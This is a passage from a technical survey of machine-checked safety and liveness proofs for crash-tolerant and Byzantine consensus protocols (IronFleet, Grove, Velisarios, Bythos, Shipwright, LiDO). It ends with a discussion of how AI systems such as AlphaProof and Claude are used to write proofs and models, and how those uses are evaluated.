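The layers are connected by refinement, a proof that a simpler specification allows everything a detailed system does. At the protocol layer, the key invariant is that no two nodes decide different batches of requests for the same position in the log. A new leader must hear from f + 1 nodes before it proposes anything, and these overlap with any quorum that might have accepted an earlier proposal. Several replicas execute each batch, but the specification's single machine executes it once, so the team let the single machine advance when a quorum has voted for the batch.

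The protocol layer treats a node's handling of a message as one indivisible step, but on real machines these operations overlap. Dafny checks that each operation finishes receiving before it starts sending. A short argument on paper then shows that overlapping operations can be reordered into indivisible steps without changing the outcome.

For the Paxos library, the protocol and its safety proof take about 4,600 lines. Proving that the implementation matches the protocol takes another 7,500, plus shared libraries. The whole project took about 3.7 person-years, including developing the method, proving liveness, and work on a second system that spreads a key-value store over several machines. The Paxos library's peak throughput was within a factor of 2.4 of an unverified implementation's.

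*Grove* (Sharma, Jung and colleagues, 2023) uses separation logic in Rocq to verify Go code that runs many threads on each machine. A proof in this logic divides the system's state into resources, such as variables or files, and tracks which thread owns each one. Because other threads can't change a resource that a thread owns, the team can check the code line by line, without considering every possible interleaving of the threads' steps.

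Their main example is vKV, a replicated key-value store that supports reconfiguration. A write is complete only when every server has applied it. To replace the servers, vKV first freezes one of them and copies its data to the new group. Freezing one server stops the old group from completing further writes, and that server already has every completed write. A separate service, replicated with Paxos, records which group is current.

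vKV also uses leases, which no earlier verification framework could handle. A lease is a promise that the group won't change before a certain time, so a server with a valid lease can answer read requests without asking the others. If the lease has expired, the server might return old data, because a new group may already have accepted new writes. The proof therefore has to account for clocks that differ slightly between machines. Sharma and colleagues report about 12 lines of proof per line of code. On a single core without replication, vKV reaches 67–73% of the throughput of Redis, a popular unverified store. Grove can't prove liveness.

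### Velisarios: how to model a liar

Verdi, IronFleet and Grove assume that nodes follow their code until they crash. A model with Byzantine nodes must let those nodes do anything except forge signatures.

Velisarios, a Rocq framework from 2018, was the first used to prove the safety of an implementation of PBFT. It describes an execution as a collection of events, each at a particular node, and a relation recording which events happened before others. At a normal event, a node receives a message, and its code determines its new state and the messages it sends. At a Byzantine event, the code determines neither, so the proof can assume nothing about what the node does. The proof separately assumes that at most f nodes are faulty.

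Velisarios doesn't model the mathematics of signatures. It has one abstract function for signing data and another for checking a signature, and it connects them to the execution through an assumption. Suppose a node receives data with a valid signature from node A. Then there was an earlier event at which someone signed that data, and one of two things is true:

- A was honest and sent the signed data in a message that its code produced.
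- A was Byzantine, and either signed the data itself or let another faulty node use its key.

To make use of the overlap between quorums, the proof needs the assumption that any message carrying an honest replica's signature was sent by that replica. PBFT gives each request a sequence number, and a replica needs matching signed messages from a quorum before it can treat the number as settled. Suppose two replicas collected such messages for different requests with the same number, under the same leader. Any two quorums share an honest replica, so some honest replica's signature appears on messages for both requests. By the assumption, that replica sent both messages. But an honest replica's code never sends two conflicting messages under the same leader, so this is impossible.

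Changing leaders is harder, because a new leader must not reassign a number that some replica already treats as settled. The new leader must therefore collect signed reports from a quorum, which again includes an honest replica with the relevant information. The final theorem is that honest replicas never send a client different answers to the same request.

The PBFT development has about 20,000 lines of specifications and 22,000 lines of proof. It and the framework together took about one person-year. Lamport's *Mechanically Checked Safety Proof of a Byzantine Paxos Algorithm* is much more abstract, and provides TLA+ proofs for a model of PBFT's core consensus algorithm.

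### Bythos: building protocols from verified parts

A proof as large as the one for PBFT is hard to reuse for another protocol. *Compositional Verification of Composite Byzantine Protocols* (Zhao, Pîrlea and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem with Bythos, a Rocq framework for combining smaller protocols and their proofs.

Bythos uses an ordinary transition system instead of events. In a Byzantine step, a faulty node adds a message to the network under its own name or that of another faulty node. The set of faulty nodes is a variable, so the theorems hold whichever nodes are faulty. The proofs assume that Byzantine nodes can reuse an honest node's signature only if it has already appeared in a message.

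Provable Broadcast is the simplest example. A sender proposes a value, and each honest node signs the first valid value it receives from that sender. The sender combines n − f signatures into a certificate. Two different values can't both get certificates, because some honest node would have had to sign both.

Zhao and colleagues find the inductive invariant by collecting "knowledge lemmas", which connect a node's memory to the messages it has sent or received. For example, if an honest node has recorded that it signed a value, it must have received a message proposing that value. They combine these lemmas to prove the main theorems. Each protocol needed 10 to 20 lemmas, and the team found all of them by hand.

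Running Provable Broadcast a second time, with the first certificate as evidence, gives a stronger guarantee. If the second round also produces a certificate, at least n − 2f honest nodes hold the first one, and no other value can have a competing certificate. The proof takes only five lines because it combines theorems about single rounds.

Tendermint, Casper and HotStuff, three protocols behind major blockchains, all have a loop of this kind at their core, but Bythos hasn't verified any of them in full. Its other examples are Reliable Broadcast and the Accountable Confirmer, which identifies culprits if too many nodes are Byzantine. Bythos also supports proofs of liveness. It translates its protocols to OCaml, and about 200 lines of unverified code connect them to a network.

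### Blockchain models and recent work

The Rocq proof for Algorand, a proof-of-stake blockchain, covers a model with explicit timeouts and network delays. It shows that the protocol never certifies two different blocks in the same round, even if an adversary controls when every message arrives. The Rocq code has about 2,000 lines of specification and 4,000 of proof. The original Stellar proof and its Veil version also cover a model, which is simpler than the real protocol.

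Zhao and colleagues also list proof-assistant work on the safety of Casper and HotStuff. *Formalizing Nakamoto-Style Proof of Stake* (2020) covers blockchains in which nodes adopt the longest chain instead of voting on each block, but its proof depends on a known limit on message delays.

Some newer Rocq projects try to prove a property once for a whole family of protocols. *AdoB* (Honoré, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) defines one abstract model for both crash and Byzantine faults, proves it safe, and shows that Fast Paxos and a variant of Jolteon, a descendant of HotStuff, refine it. *SureDistrib* (Qiu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses refinement to replace an abstract component of a Byzantine protocol with a real one, though its main result is about termination. In Lean, Veil's collection of 16 models is the most substantial recent addition.

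### Comparing the costs

| Project | What is proved | Tool | Model or code | Faults | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdi's Raft | Linearizability | Rocq | OCaml code | Crashes and reboots; lost, duplicated and reordered messages | 50,000 lines of proof for 530 of code |
| IronFleet | A Paxos library and a key-value store match their specifications | Dafny | C# code | Stopped nodes; lost, duplicated and delayed messages | 39,300 lines of proof for 5,100 of code; 3.7 person-years |
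| Grove | Safety of a key-value store with leases and reconfiguration | Rocq | Go code | Crashes; lost and duplicated messages; imprecise clocks | About 12 lines of proof per line of code |
| Velisarios's PBFT | Agreement | Rocq | OCaml code | Byzantine nodes | 20,000 lines of specification, 22,000 of proof; about 1 person-year |
| Algorand | One certified block per round | Rocq | Model | Byzantine nodes; adversary controls message delivery | 2,000 lines of specification, 4,000 of proof |
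| Bythos | Three broadcast and accountability protocols, and combinations of them | Rocq | OCaml code | Byzantine nodes | 7,100 lines in total |
| Stellar | Agreement | Ivy and Isabelle/HOL; Veil | Simplified model | Byzantine nodes | – |

The figures are only a rough guide. Verdi's Raft has about 94 lines of proof per line of code and IronFleet about 8, partly because Dafny's solver automates proof steps that Rocq users had to write themselves. The ratio also depends on how compact the code is, and Verdi's Raft is very compact at 530 lines. IronFleet's total includes about 10,000 lines for liveness, which Verdi doesn't prove. Bythos's total is small mainly because its protocols are small.

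Proofs about running code take a lot of work. *DissProve* (2026), which presents an automated alternative, calls the effort behind Verdi's Raft proof prohibitive at scale.

### Widely deployed protocols still lack full proofs

A full proof of a deployed system would cover its production code, including features such as reconfiguration. None of the proofs in the table does this for a widely used system. Verdi's Raft is a separate program from etcd, which stores the configuration of Kubernetes clusters, so its proof doesn't cover etcd's code. The MongoDB proof covers a model of reconfiguration. The proofs for Algorand, Stellar, Tendermint, HotStuff and Ethereum's Casper don't cover deployed software either. PBFT has a verified implementation, but the Velisarios team wrote it specifically to verify it.

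Verifying existing software is harder than writing new software with a proof in mind. Hawblitzel and colleagues chose to write new code in a language designed for verification. Lee, Yi and colleagues (2026) point out that Verdi, IronFleet and Grove also require every verified component to be in the same proof framework. A production database has many components that weren't written for such a framework, so a team would have to translate or rewrite them before proving anything about the whole database.

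## Why is liveness harder, and which liveness proofs exist?

Verdi's Raft, Grove and Velisarios have only safety proofs, so a cluster running their code could hang forever without contradicting any theorem. Researchers have long paid less attention to liveness than to safety. *What's Live?* (Chand and Liu, 2020) examines 31 consensus algorithms and variants. Only 18 come with any mention of liveness, and 11 have some kind of liveness proof.

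Liveness is harder partly because it concerns infinite executions, and partly because it depends on how the network behaves.

### A counterexample never ends

A cluster that has not decided yet might still decide later, so a counterexample to liveness has to be infinite. Tools therefore look for a lasso, an execution that returns to a state it has already visited. Repeating the loop forever gives an infinite execution in which no node decides.

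Two-phase HotStuff, a simplified protocol that HotStuff's designers discuss for teaching purposes, shows how a safe protocol can fail to make progress. It runs in views, periods that each have one designated leader. A node locks on a block when it learns that a quorum voted for it, and then normally rejects conflicting blocks. Decouchant, Ozkan and Zhou (2023), in *Liveness Checking of the HotStuff Protocol Family*, describe an execution with four nodes, of which node 1 is Byzantine:

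- Node 1 leads the first view. It collects a quorum of votes for block B₁ but shows them only to node 3, which locks on B₁.
- Node 2 leads the second view. The network delays node 3's report of its lock, so node 2 proposes a conflicting block, B₂. Nodes 2 and 4 lock on B₂, and node 3 rejects it.

No node has decided anything, so agreement still holds. But if delays keep producing this pattern, some nodes lock on each new block while others reject it, and no block ever gets enough votes. The leader can prevent this by waiting for reports from all honest nodes before it proposes a block.

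Testers often set a time limit and report a violation if no new block appears. A short limit causes false alarms, and a long one makes tests slow. Decouchant and colleagues looked for lassos instead, comparing only selected parts of each state. They found all the known violations in the HotStuff family, with fewer false alarms than with a time limit.

### Why an inductive invariant is not enough

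A protocol's inductive invariant would still hold if the nodes never took a step, so it can't prove termination by itself.

Plausible liveness, a weaker property, means that a decision always remains possible. The Rocq proof for Ethereum's Casper includes it. In *LiDO*, Qiu, Kim and colleagues (2024) consider this inadequate because an adversary can keep delaying the decision even though it is always possible.

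A proof that the decision really happens needs an assumption that nodes and the network keep working. This assumption is called fairness, and it has two common forms:

- Weak fairness: if a step is possible at every moment from some point on, it eventually happens.
- Strong fairness: if a step becomes possible again and again, it eventually happens, even if it is impossible at times in between.

A typical fairness assumption for networks is that if an honest node keeps sending a message to another honest node, at least one copy arrives, with no limit on how long that takes.

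FloodSet, the protocol from the Veil tutorial, shows how fairness leads to a proof. Assume weak fairness for advanceRound and for each node's nodeDecide action, and define

m = (t + 1 − round) + (number of live nodes that have not decided).

The three actions affect m as follows:

- advanceRound lowers the first term by 1.
- crash lowers the second term by 1, because nodes can crash only before the last round ends and no node has decided by then.
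- nodeDecide lowers the second term by 1 when a node first decides. If the node repeats its decision, m stays the same.

No action raises m. While m is above 0, at least one fair action would lower it: advanceRound if rounds remain, and otherwise nodeDecide for a node that hasn't decided. That action stays possible until m falls, so by fairness m must fall. Since m is a non-negative whole number, it eventually reaches 0, and then every live node has decided.

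The liveness argument still relies on two invariants, that the round number never exceeds t + 1 and that no node decides before the last round is over.

### The Fischer–Lynch–Paterson result

FloodSet can rely on every message arriving within its round. In an asynchronous network, messages can take arbitrarily long and nodes have no clocks, so they can't tell a slow node from a crashed one. Michael Fischer, Nancy Lynch and Michael Paterson proved in 1985 that deterministic consensus is impossible in such a network if even one node may crash.

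If a deterministic protocol always satisfies agreement, can decide either 0 or 1 depending on what the nodes propose, and has to tolerate one crash, then it has an infinite execution in which no node ever decides. This is true even if the network eventually delivers every message.

The proof calls a state bivalent if both decisions are still possible from it. No node can have decided in such a state, because agreement would then rule out the other value. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson showed two things:

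- Some initial state is bivalent.
- From any bivalent state, and for any message that is waiting, there is a sequence of steps that ends with the delivery of that message and leads to another bivalent state.

An adversary who controls message timing can therefore start in a bivalent state and repeatedly choose the message that has waited longest, so that every message arrives but no node ever decides.

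The theorem proves that such an execution exists, but the execution may be unlikely. Randomization is one way around this. If nodes toss coins that the adversary can't predict, executions without a decision still exist, but the protocol can guarantee that nodes decide with probability 1. Proving this requires reasoning about probabilities.

The other way is to assume partial synchrony, which means that after some unknown moment, called the global stabilization time, all messages arrive within a bounded delay. Before then, the network may delay messages arbitrarily, and in some versions lose them. Qiu and colleagues assume that nodes know the bound but not when it starts to hold. In another version, the bound always holds but nodes don't know what it is. *Liveness and Latency of Byzantine State-Machine Replication* (Bravo, Chockler and Gotsman, 2022) makes a weaker assumption, under which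 nodes know neither the bound nor when it starts to hold. Like PBFT, protocols designed for partial synchrony are always safe but guarantee progress only once the network has stabilized.

### A worked example with timeouts

Most of these protocols run in views. If a timeout expires before the nodes decide, they move to the next view, which has a different leader.

Suppose one of four nodes is Byzantine and the network has stabilized. The nodes enter each view together and take turns leading. Each message takes 1 second, and a decision takes three messages in a row: the leader's proposal and two rounds of votes. A view therefore needs 3 seconds. The nodes don't know this, so they start with a timeout of 1 second and double it for each new view.

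| View | Timeout | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 s | 0–1 s | Too short |
| 2 | 2 s | 1–3 s | Too short |
| 3 | 4 s | 3–7 s | Decision at 6 s if the leader is honest |
| 4 | 8 s | 7–15 s | Otherwise, decision at 10 s |

Only one node is faulty, so if it leads view 3, the leader of view 4 must be honest. The nodes therefore decide by second 10. If the timeout stayed at 2 seconds, they would never decide, even with four honest nodes and a perfect network.

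This proof's measure is the number of views left before the first view that is long enough and has an honest leader. It starts at no more than 3 and falls by 1 with each new view.

### Getting the nodes into the same view

The example assumes that nodes enter each view together, and a real proof must mainly add a justification for this. Before the network stabilizes, clocks drift apart and messages get lost, so nodes can end up in very different views. *Making Byzantine Consensus Live (Extended Version)* (Bravo, Chockler and Gotsman, 2020) describes a case with four nodes, one of them faulty. The three honest nodes are in views v₁, v₂ and v₂ + 1, with v₁ far behind the other two. A decision needs three nodes in the same view, but no two honest nodes share one.

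Their protocol FastSync brings the nodes back together:

- When a node's timer expires, it doesn't move on immediately. It broadcasts a wish to enter the next view.
- Each node remembers the highest view that each of the others has wished for.
- To enter view v, a node needs wishes from 2f + 1 nodes for v or a later view.
- If f + 1 nodes have wished for v or a later view, a node that hasn't yet done so broadcasts a wish for v too.

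The last rule is needed because a Byzantine node might send its wish to only some nodes. Among f + 1 nodes at least one is honest, so repeating the wish is safe, and the repeated wishes make up for any that the Byzantine node withheld.

Let δ be the longest message delay after stabilization, and F(v) the timeout for view v. Bravo and colleagues prove that, from some view on, all honest nodes enter each view within 2δ of one another. They also prove that no honest node enters view v + 1 until at least F(v) after the first honest node enters v. All honest nodes are therefore in view v together for at least F(v) − 2δ.

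In the worked example, δ is 1 second, so a timeout of 4 seconds guarantees nodes only 2 seconds together in a view, which is too short. A timeout of 8 seconds guarantees them 6, which is enough. If nodes may enter a view at different times, a decision is therefore guaranteed only from view 4 on, or from view 5 if the leader of view 4 is faulty.

Small changes to these rules can break liveness. Suppose a node leaves view r only when it has 2f + 1 timeout messages for exactly that view. Qiu and colleagues point out that this protocol isn't live unless nodes also forward one another's messages. It also becomes live if nodes enter view r after f + 1 timeouts for r, but they then have to keep timeouts for many views, and Byzantine nodes can flood them with messages. Counting timeouts for later views as well solves this, because a node then needs to store only the latest timeout from each sender.

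PBFT's mechanism for changing views long lacked a rigorous proof. PBFT's designers gave a detailed safety proof but only a brief informal argument for liveness, which Bravo and colleagues say left out the most critical properties. They believe their 2022 pen-and-paper proof is the first rigorous one for PBFT's core algorithm.

### Three methods for machine-checked proofs

The FloodSet proof used a measure that must fall. Shipwright, described below, extends this method to Byzantine protocols.

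A second method turns liveness into a safety property, so that tools for finding and checking invariants can handle it. For a protocol with finitely many states, the tool saves a copy of the state at an arbitrary moment. It then checks that the protocol never returns to the saved state, still undecided, after every fairness condition has been met again. If this holds, every fair execution must decide, because with finitely many states, a fair execution that never decided would eventually make such a return.

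With an unlimited number of nodes, states may never repeat. A 2017 technique by Padon and colleagues therefore compares only a finite part of the state, roughly the part involving nodes and values the execution has already used. This can cause false alarms, because that part may look unchanged even when the protocol has made progress elsewhere. Researchers have used the technique for several Byzantine protocols, including Stellar's.

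The third method replaces "eventually" with a deadline, which turns a liveness property into a safety property. For example, "the system eventually commits a request" becomes "the system commits a request within 10 seconds", which a finite execution can violate. LiDO combines this idea with refinement.

### Shipwright: liveness for PBFT code

*Shipwright* (Leung, Zeldovich and Kaashoek, 2025) presents a Dafny framework for proving safety and liveness of systems with Byzantine nodes. Its main example is an implementation of PBFT that agrees on a single log entry. The implementation assumes partial synchrony, and Dafny translates it into executable Go code.

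A Shipwright specification lists tasks that must eventually happen, such as the delivery of a message or a node's decision. For each task, the developer defines a completion measure. Suppose a node is waiting for votes from two honest nodes. Fairness guarantees that each vote arrives eventually, so for any given execution there is a countdown to the next arrival. The proof can use this countdown without knowing its length. The measure is a pair of numbers: how many honest nodes still have to be heard from, and the countdown to the next vote. It might develop like this:

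(2, 3), (2, 2), (2, 1), (1, 50), (1, 49), …

The second number can increase when a vote arrives, but only because the first has fallen. Such a sequence can't continue forever, so the node eventually has all the votes.

Dafny only has to check that each step either completes the task or lowers its measure. These checks involve neighbouring states instead of infinite executions, so they suit an SMT solver much better. Leung and colleagues proved once, within the framework, that these checks imply liveness.

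The measure for the whole protocol resembles the one in the worked example. It combines the wait until the network stabilizes, how much longer the timeout needs to be, and the number of views until an honest leader's turn. To keep the proof manageable, the team divided each view into four sub-protocols, verified them separately and combined the results. The two rounds of voting use the same code, so one proof covers both.

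The most interesting bug that the team caught was in its own code for changing views. When PBFT's nodes give up on a view, they send signed view-change messages, and the next leader attaches these to the message that starts the new view. The bug appears in the following situation:

1. Up to view k, the network drops the final votes. A value gets through the first round of voting but no node decides. Later leaders now have to carry this value forward.
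2. In view k + 1, the network drops the first-round votes too.
3. The network recovers completely. All nodes sign view-change messages which report that the value got through the first round in view k.
4. The honest leader of view k + 2 attaches these messages but encodes them incorrectly. The signatures no longer match, and the nodes reject the very signatures that they have just made.

The same thing happens in every later view, so the nodes never decide. No node accepts an invalid signature or a wrong value, so a safety proof would not have found the problem. Shipwright caught the problem because it requires every message from an honest node to contain only valid signatures.

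The team also found that a node could start its timer too early, which would prevent any view from finishing in time. Two other bugs affected safety because they let nodes accept certificates with too few signatures.

Of the 31,138 lines in the PBFT part, 1,888 are implementation and 28,984 are specifications and proofs of the sub-protocols, or about 15 lines per line of implementation. Readers have to trust the 266-line top-level specification and 1,351 lines of the framework, which include the network model and the Go code for networking and signatures.

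However, Leung and colleagues acknowledge that when the paper appeared, they had not yet proved everything the end-to-end theorem requires and were still working on the proofs that connect the sequence of views to the rest of the system. The theorem also doesn't cover replies to clients. Because the system agrees on only one entry, a malicious first leader can make the nodes settle on an empty value, so a client's request may never go through.

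### LiDO: deadlines instead of "eventually"

LiDO is a Rocq framework from a team based mainly at Yale. Qiu and colleagues used it to prove safety and liveness for Jolteon, a partially synchronous descendant of HotStuff.

The proof divides each execution, starting at some point after stabilization, into segments of length Δ, the known bound on message delays. Partial synchrony then means that any message sent from one honest node to another by the end of one segment arrives by the end of the next, so the proof doesn't need a continuous clock.

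The framework's abstract model of consensus contains a tree of proposed and committed requests, the current view, and the time remaining before any honest node in that view might time out. The remaining time can decrease by at most one unit per segment, and the adversary can't end a view while time remains. In Jolteon, a leader needs at most Δ to enter the view and 2Δ for each of two rounds of voting, so 5Δ is enough for an honest leader to commit a request.

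The team then proved that Jolteon refines this model, including the deadlines. This implies that after stabilization, every new view with an honest leader commits a request. The system therefore keeps committing requests forever, but it might never commit a particular client's request. Bravo and colleagues' pen-and-paper proof for PBFT gives the stronger guarantee that every command an honest process submits is eventually executed.

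The Jolteon models and safety proof take about 4,000 lines, and the liveness proof takes only about 1,800. IronFleet's liveness proofs take about 10,000. The systems differ, but this suggests that with a good abstraction, liveness can take fairly little work to prove.

Qiu and colleagues also verified pipelined Jolteon, in which one view's second round of voting is also the next view's first round, so committing a request takes two honest leaders in a row. With n = 3f + 1 and rotating leaders, two honest leaders must be consecutive somewhere in the rotation, because separating all the honest leaders would require at least half of the nodes to be Byzantine.

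The team translated the simpler, unpipelined version to OCaml and ran it on four nodes, with handwritten code for the timer and the network. LiDO's proof is finished, but it treats signatures as an abstraction, and the code doesn't implement them. Leung and colleagues point out that LiDO therefore could not have caught their signature bug.

*LiDO-DAG* (2025) extends this work to protocols that avoid the bottleneck of a single leader. These protocols separate spreading data from deciding its order, and organize the data as a directed acyclic graph. This raises throughput but makes the safety and liveness arguments considerably more complicated, and most such protocols have had only paper proofs.

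### Other liveness proofs and what they assume

Many liveness proofs leave out the timers. They show that if some view has an honest leader and no node leaves it early, the nodes reach a decision. They don't show that such a view ever occurs, so liveness also depends on what is assumed about the network.

| Proof | Network assumption | Faults | Tool | Model or code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet | Messages eventually arrive within a known bound | Crashes | Dafny | C# code |
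| Stellar | Eventual synchrony, but see below | Byzantine | Ivy and Isabelle/HOL | Model |
| Nakamoto-style proof of stake | Synchronous, with a known bound | Byzantine | Rocq | Model |
| Red Belly | Fairness conditions | Byzantine | ByMC | Model |
| Bythos | Asynchronous; messages eventually arrive | Byzantine | Rocq | OCaml code |
| LiDO's Jolteon | Partial synchrony | Byzantine | Rocq | Model; OCaml code for the unpipelined version |
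| Shipwright's PBFT | Partial synchrony | Byzantine | Dafny | Go code; proof incomplete |
| Veil's FloodSet | Synchronous rounds | Crashes | Lean | Model |

IronFleet also assumes that, from some point on, a leader and a quorum never fail. Leung and colleagues note that its liveness proof is separate from its refinement proof, which makes it difficult to prove liveness for applications built on the library.

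Bythos can prove liveness in an asynchronous network because its protocols are not full consensus protocols. In Reliable Broadcast, for example, nodes don't have to accept anything if the sender is faulty, so the Fischer–Lynch–Paterson result doesn't apply.

The model-checked liveness proof for Red Belly relies on fairness conditions, and only a pen-and-paper argument connects them to partial synchrony. Losa and Dodds, who verified Stellar, say their liveness result holds under eventual synchrony. Qiu and colleagues nevertheless list both proofs among those that don't cover partially synchronous protocols.

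*Formalizing Nakamoto-Style Proof of Stake* divides liveness into two properties. Chain growth means that honest nodes' chains keep getting longer, and chain quality means that any long enough stretch of a chain contains a block from an honest node. Both require honest nodes to hold more than half of the stake, while the safety proof requires more than two thirds. A lottery decides who may add a block, and the proof assumes suitable lottery results without calculating their probability.

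A recent Isabelle/HOL proof assumes even more. *The Cross-Domain State Preservation Functor* (Kim, 2026) verifies a system that applies regulators' orders, such as freezing an asset, across several blockchains. The proof that every order eventually takes effect assumes a limit on how long Byzantine leaders can stay in charge. The model has no network messages and treats Byzantine nodes only as nodes that may fail to make progress, so the proof is little evidence that a real network with Byzantine nodes would keep working.

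Weak tool support has also held back liveness proofs. In 2018 the programmer Thomas Leonard used TLAPS to prove that a protocol for communication between virtual machines never corrupts data. He could not prove that the data eventually arrives, because TLAPS supported very little temporal logic, the logic of "always" and "eventually". Leonard (2026) later returned to the liveness proof.

The Lean tool Veil has only recently gained support for liveness, which was only planned in an earlier README. In version 2.0, users can model check temporal properties with `#temporal_check` and prove them with `prove_temporal_by`. According to Lean's page for Veil, the FloodSet example checks several temporal properties and proves one of them. FloodSet is a much easier case than PBFT or Jolteon because it is synchronous and tolerates only crashes.

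### Competing claims to be first

Several of these projects claim to be the first of their kind, and most of the claims hold only with qualifications.

*Formalizing Nakamoto-Style Proof of Stake* (2020) claims the first machine-checked proof of both safety and liveness for a consensus algorithm. IronFleet had already proved both for Paxos in 2015, though only for crash faults. The 2020 paper also makes the narrower claim of being first in a Byzantine setting, but the Stellar proof dates from the same year. The paper's table of earlier work covers only Rocq proofs, and its claim to be first is more convincing among those.

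Qiu and colleagues claim the first machine-checked liveness proof for a Byzantine consensus protocol with substantial optimizations such as pipelining. None of the other proofs described here contradicts this claim.

Honoré and colleagues claim that AdoB has the first machine-checked safety and liveness proofs to treat crash and Byzantine faults in a unified way. Qiu and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, point out that liveness of AdoB's abstract model doesn't carry over to the network-level protocol, because AdoB's refinement proofs reorder network events and so lose information about timing.

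Leung and colleagues describe Shipwright as the first framework that can verify liveness of distributed system implementations and rule out bugs like the signature bug. IronFleet verified liveness of an implementation ten years earlier, so what is new in Shipwright is that it handles Byzantine nodes and the signatures in real messages. Leung and colleagues also say that no earlier work verified liveness for an executable implementation of PBFT. That appears to be true, but Shipwright had not fully done so either, because its end-to-end proof was unfinished.

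## Why is finding a proof harder than checking one, and what did AlphaProof change?

Writing the proof is the slow part of nearly every verification project. Once it is finished, a computer can check it without any insight.

Searching for a proof requires a choice at every step, while checking one in the kernel requires none. The Lean proof for one action of the Suzuki–Kasami algorithm is about ten lines long. If each line had just 100 plausible options, there would be 100¹⁰ = 10²⁰ candidate proofs. A computer that checked a million of them per second would need about three million years to try them all.

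In principle, a program can find a proof of any provable statement by brute force, listing all possible proofs in order of length and checking each one. But if the statement has no proof, the program runs forever. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently showed in 1936 that no algorithm can always tell whether a proof exists. So no algorithm can always calculate a limit on how long the shortest proof might be, because a program could then find out whether the statement is provable by checking every proof up to that length.

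Finding inductive invariants is just as hard in general. If an algorithm could find an invariant, with proofs that a kernel can check, for every safe transition system, we could use it to decide whether any computer program M halts. We would treat M as a transition system whose safety property is that M has not halted, then run M and the algorithm side by side. Either we would see M halt, or the system would be safe and the algorithm would eventually produce an invariant that proves it. Turing showed that no algorithm can decide whether every program halts, so no algorithm can find all these invariants. The problem remains undecidable even for models in EPR, where a solver can always check a proposed invariant.

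These results rule out a tool that always succeeds, but not an AI that usually does. People design protocols for reasons they can explain, so a safe real-world protocol usually has an invariant that a person could write down.

Wrong guesses from an AI also do little harm, because the kernel rejects invalid proofs. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, therefore considers writing proof scripts one of the best uses for language models. The kernel checks only the proof, but "AI proved the protocol" can mean much more than writing a proof.

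### Five different tasks

| Task | What the AI starts with | Example from FloodSet | What catches a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill in one missing step | A stated lemma and the project around it | Show that crash preserves "nodes that crashed in this round are not alive" | The kernel |
| Prove a given invariant | The model and the whole invariant | Prove initiation, consecution and safety | The kernel |
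| Find the invariant | The model and the safety property | Come up with "crashCount ≥ round + c" | The kernel, once there is a proof |
| Build code with its proof | A specification | Design a protocol that satisfies agreement, and prove that it does | The kernel, for whatever the specification covers |
| Write the specification | A description in words, or existing code | Define what it means to decide, and state agreement | Human reviewers and tests |

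Proving a given invariant can still take a lot of work, since even with all 90 of Raft's invariants written down, someone has to prove that every kind of step preserves them. But that work splits into many separate pieces, each with a fixed goal. An AI that has to find the invariant has no fixed goal. If its proof attempt fails, the invariant may be wrong, or the AI may not have searched enough for a proof.

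Writing code together with its proof can be easier than verifying existing code, because the AI can choose a design that suits the proof. That design may be slow, so a fair test must also measure performance.

No kernel can check whether a specification matches what people want. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that getting the specification right has become the bottleneck as proofs have become easier to produce. For example, someone specifying a queue shared by several threads has to decide whether to prove memory safety, linearizability or first-in, first-out order, and whether to assume that memory can run out. When the cryptography company Succinct used Claude to formalize a paper in Lean, it also found the definitions and theorem statements harder to write than the proofs. According to its report, *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, people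 spent most of their time revising Claude's definitions until a human auditor could read them.

### Has the AI seen the proof before?

The best-known protocols are poor tests of whether an AI can write proofs, because their proofs are public. A language model's training data may include Lamport's models of Paxos and Verdi's proof of Raft. A proof reproduced from training data is as valid as an original one, but it is little evidence that the AI could prove a new protocol correct.

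An attempt to model etcd shows how easy it is to miss the difference. *Can LLMs model real world systems in TLA+*, a SIGOPS article by the developers of Specula, an AI agent that writes TLA+ models, describes how they asked Claude to model etcd's Raft code. The result had correct syntax and ran in the TLC model checker, but the developers then noticed that it was essentially the model from the appendix of the Raft paper, with very little specific to etcd.

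SysMoBench tests whether an AI-written model of a system matches the real system's behavior. It records individual steps of the real system, each consisting of the state before, the action and the state after, and checks whether the AI-written model allows them. Leading language models score close to 100% on syntax but average about 46% on this comparison.

One failure involved ZooKeeper, a coordination service whose servers elect a leader by vote. Each server keeps only the latest vote from every other server. Claude Sonnet wrote a model that kept every vote, as many textbook models do, so the model could reach states that ZooKeeper never reaches. Agents that explore the code for themselves do much better, and Specula now gets a perfect score on the benchmark's current tasks.

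The same doubt applies to Claude's proof of Raft. A more convincing test would use a protocol published after the model's training ended, or a familiar protocol changed enough that its known proof no longer works.

### How AlphaProof searches for proofs

AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system from 2024, learned to find Lean proofs largely by trial and error. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) explains the method.

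Learning by trial and error takes a huge number of practice problems, and people have written comparatively few theorem statements in Lean. DeepMind therefore used a version of its language model Gemini to translate about 1 million mathematics problems from ordinary language into about 80 million Lean statements. Many are alternative translations of the same problem. Some are wrong, but even a mistranslated statement is useful practice, because AlphaProof can still try to prove or disprove it.

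AlphaProof's central component is the proof network, a neural network that takes the current Lean goal as input and outputs suggested tactics and an estimate of how much of the proof is left.

AlphaProof uses these suggestions to search a tree. The root is the theorem, and each branch applies one tactic. Lean runs the tactic and returns either an error or the goals that remain. If the theorem were that every step of FloodSet preserves a certain invariant, a case split on the kind of step would leave three goals, for crash, advanceRound and nodeDecide. AlphaProof would have to prove all three. Each goal might have dozens of tactics to try, but only one would have to work. The search concentrates on the branches the network rates most promising.

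When the search succeeds, the network trains on its steps and makes better suggestions, so the next search can solve harder problems. DeepMind had used the same cycle in AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by playing against itself. Lean determines whether a proof is correct, just as the rules of a game determine who won, so no person has to mark the attempts.

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof continues training at test time. A language model writes many variants of the problem, such as special cases and generalizations. AlphaProof trains on these and gets better at that kind of problem, ideally until it can prove the original.

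At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved a fourth. Google DeepMind (2024) announced that together they had reached silver-medal standard. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and some solutions took up to three days, whereas contestants get nine hours in total. Other systems have since done better, including Harmonic's prover Aristotle, which reached gold-medal standard on the 2025 problems.

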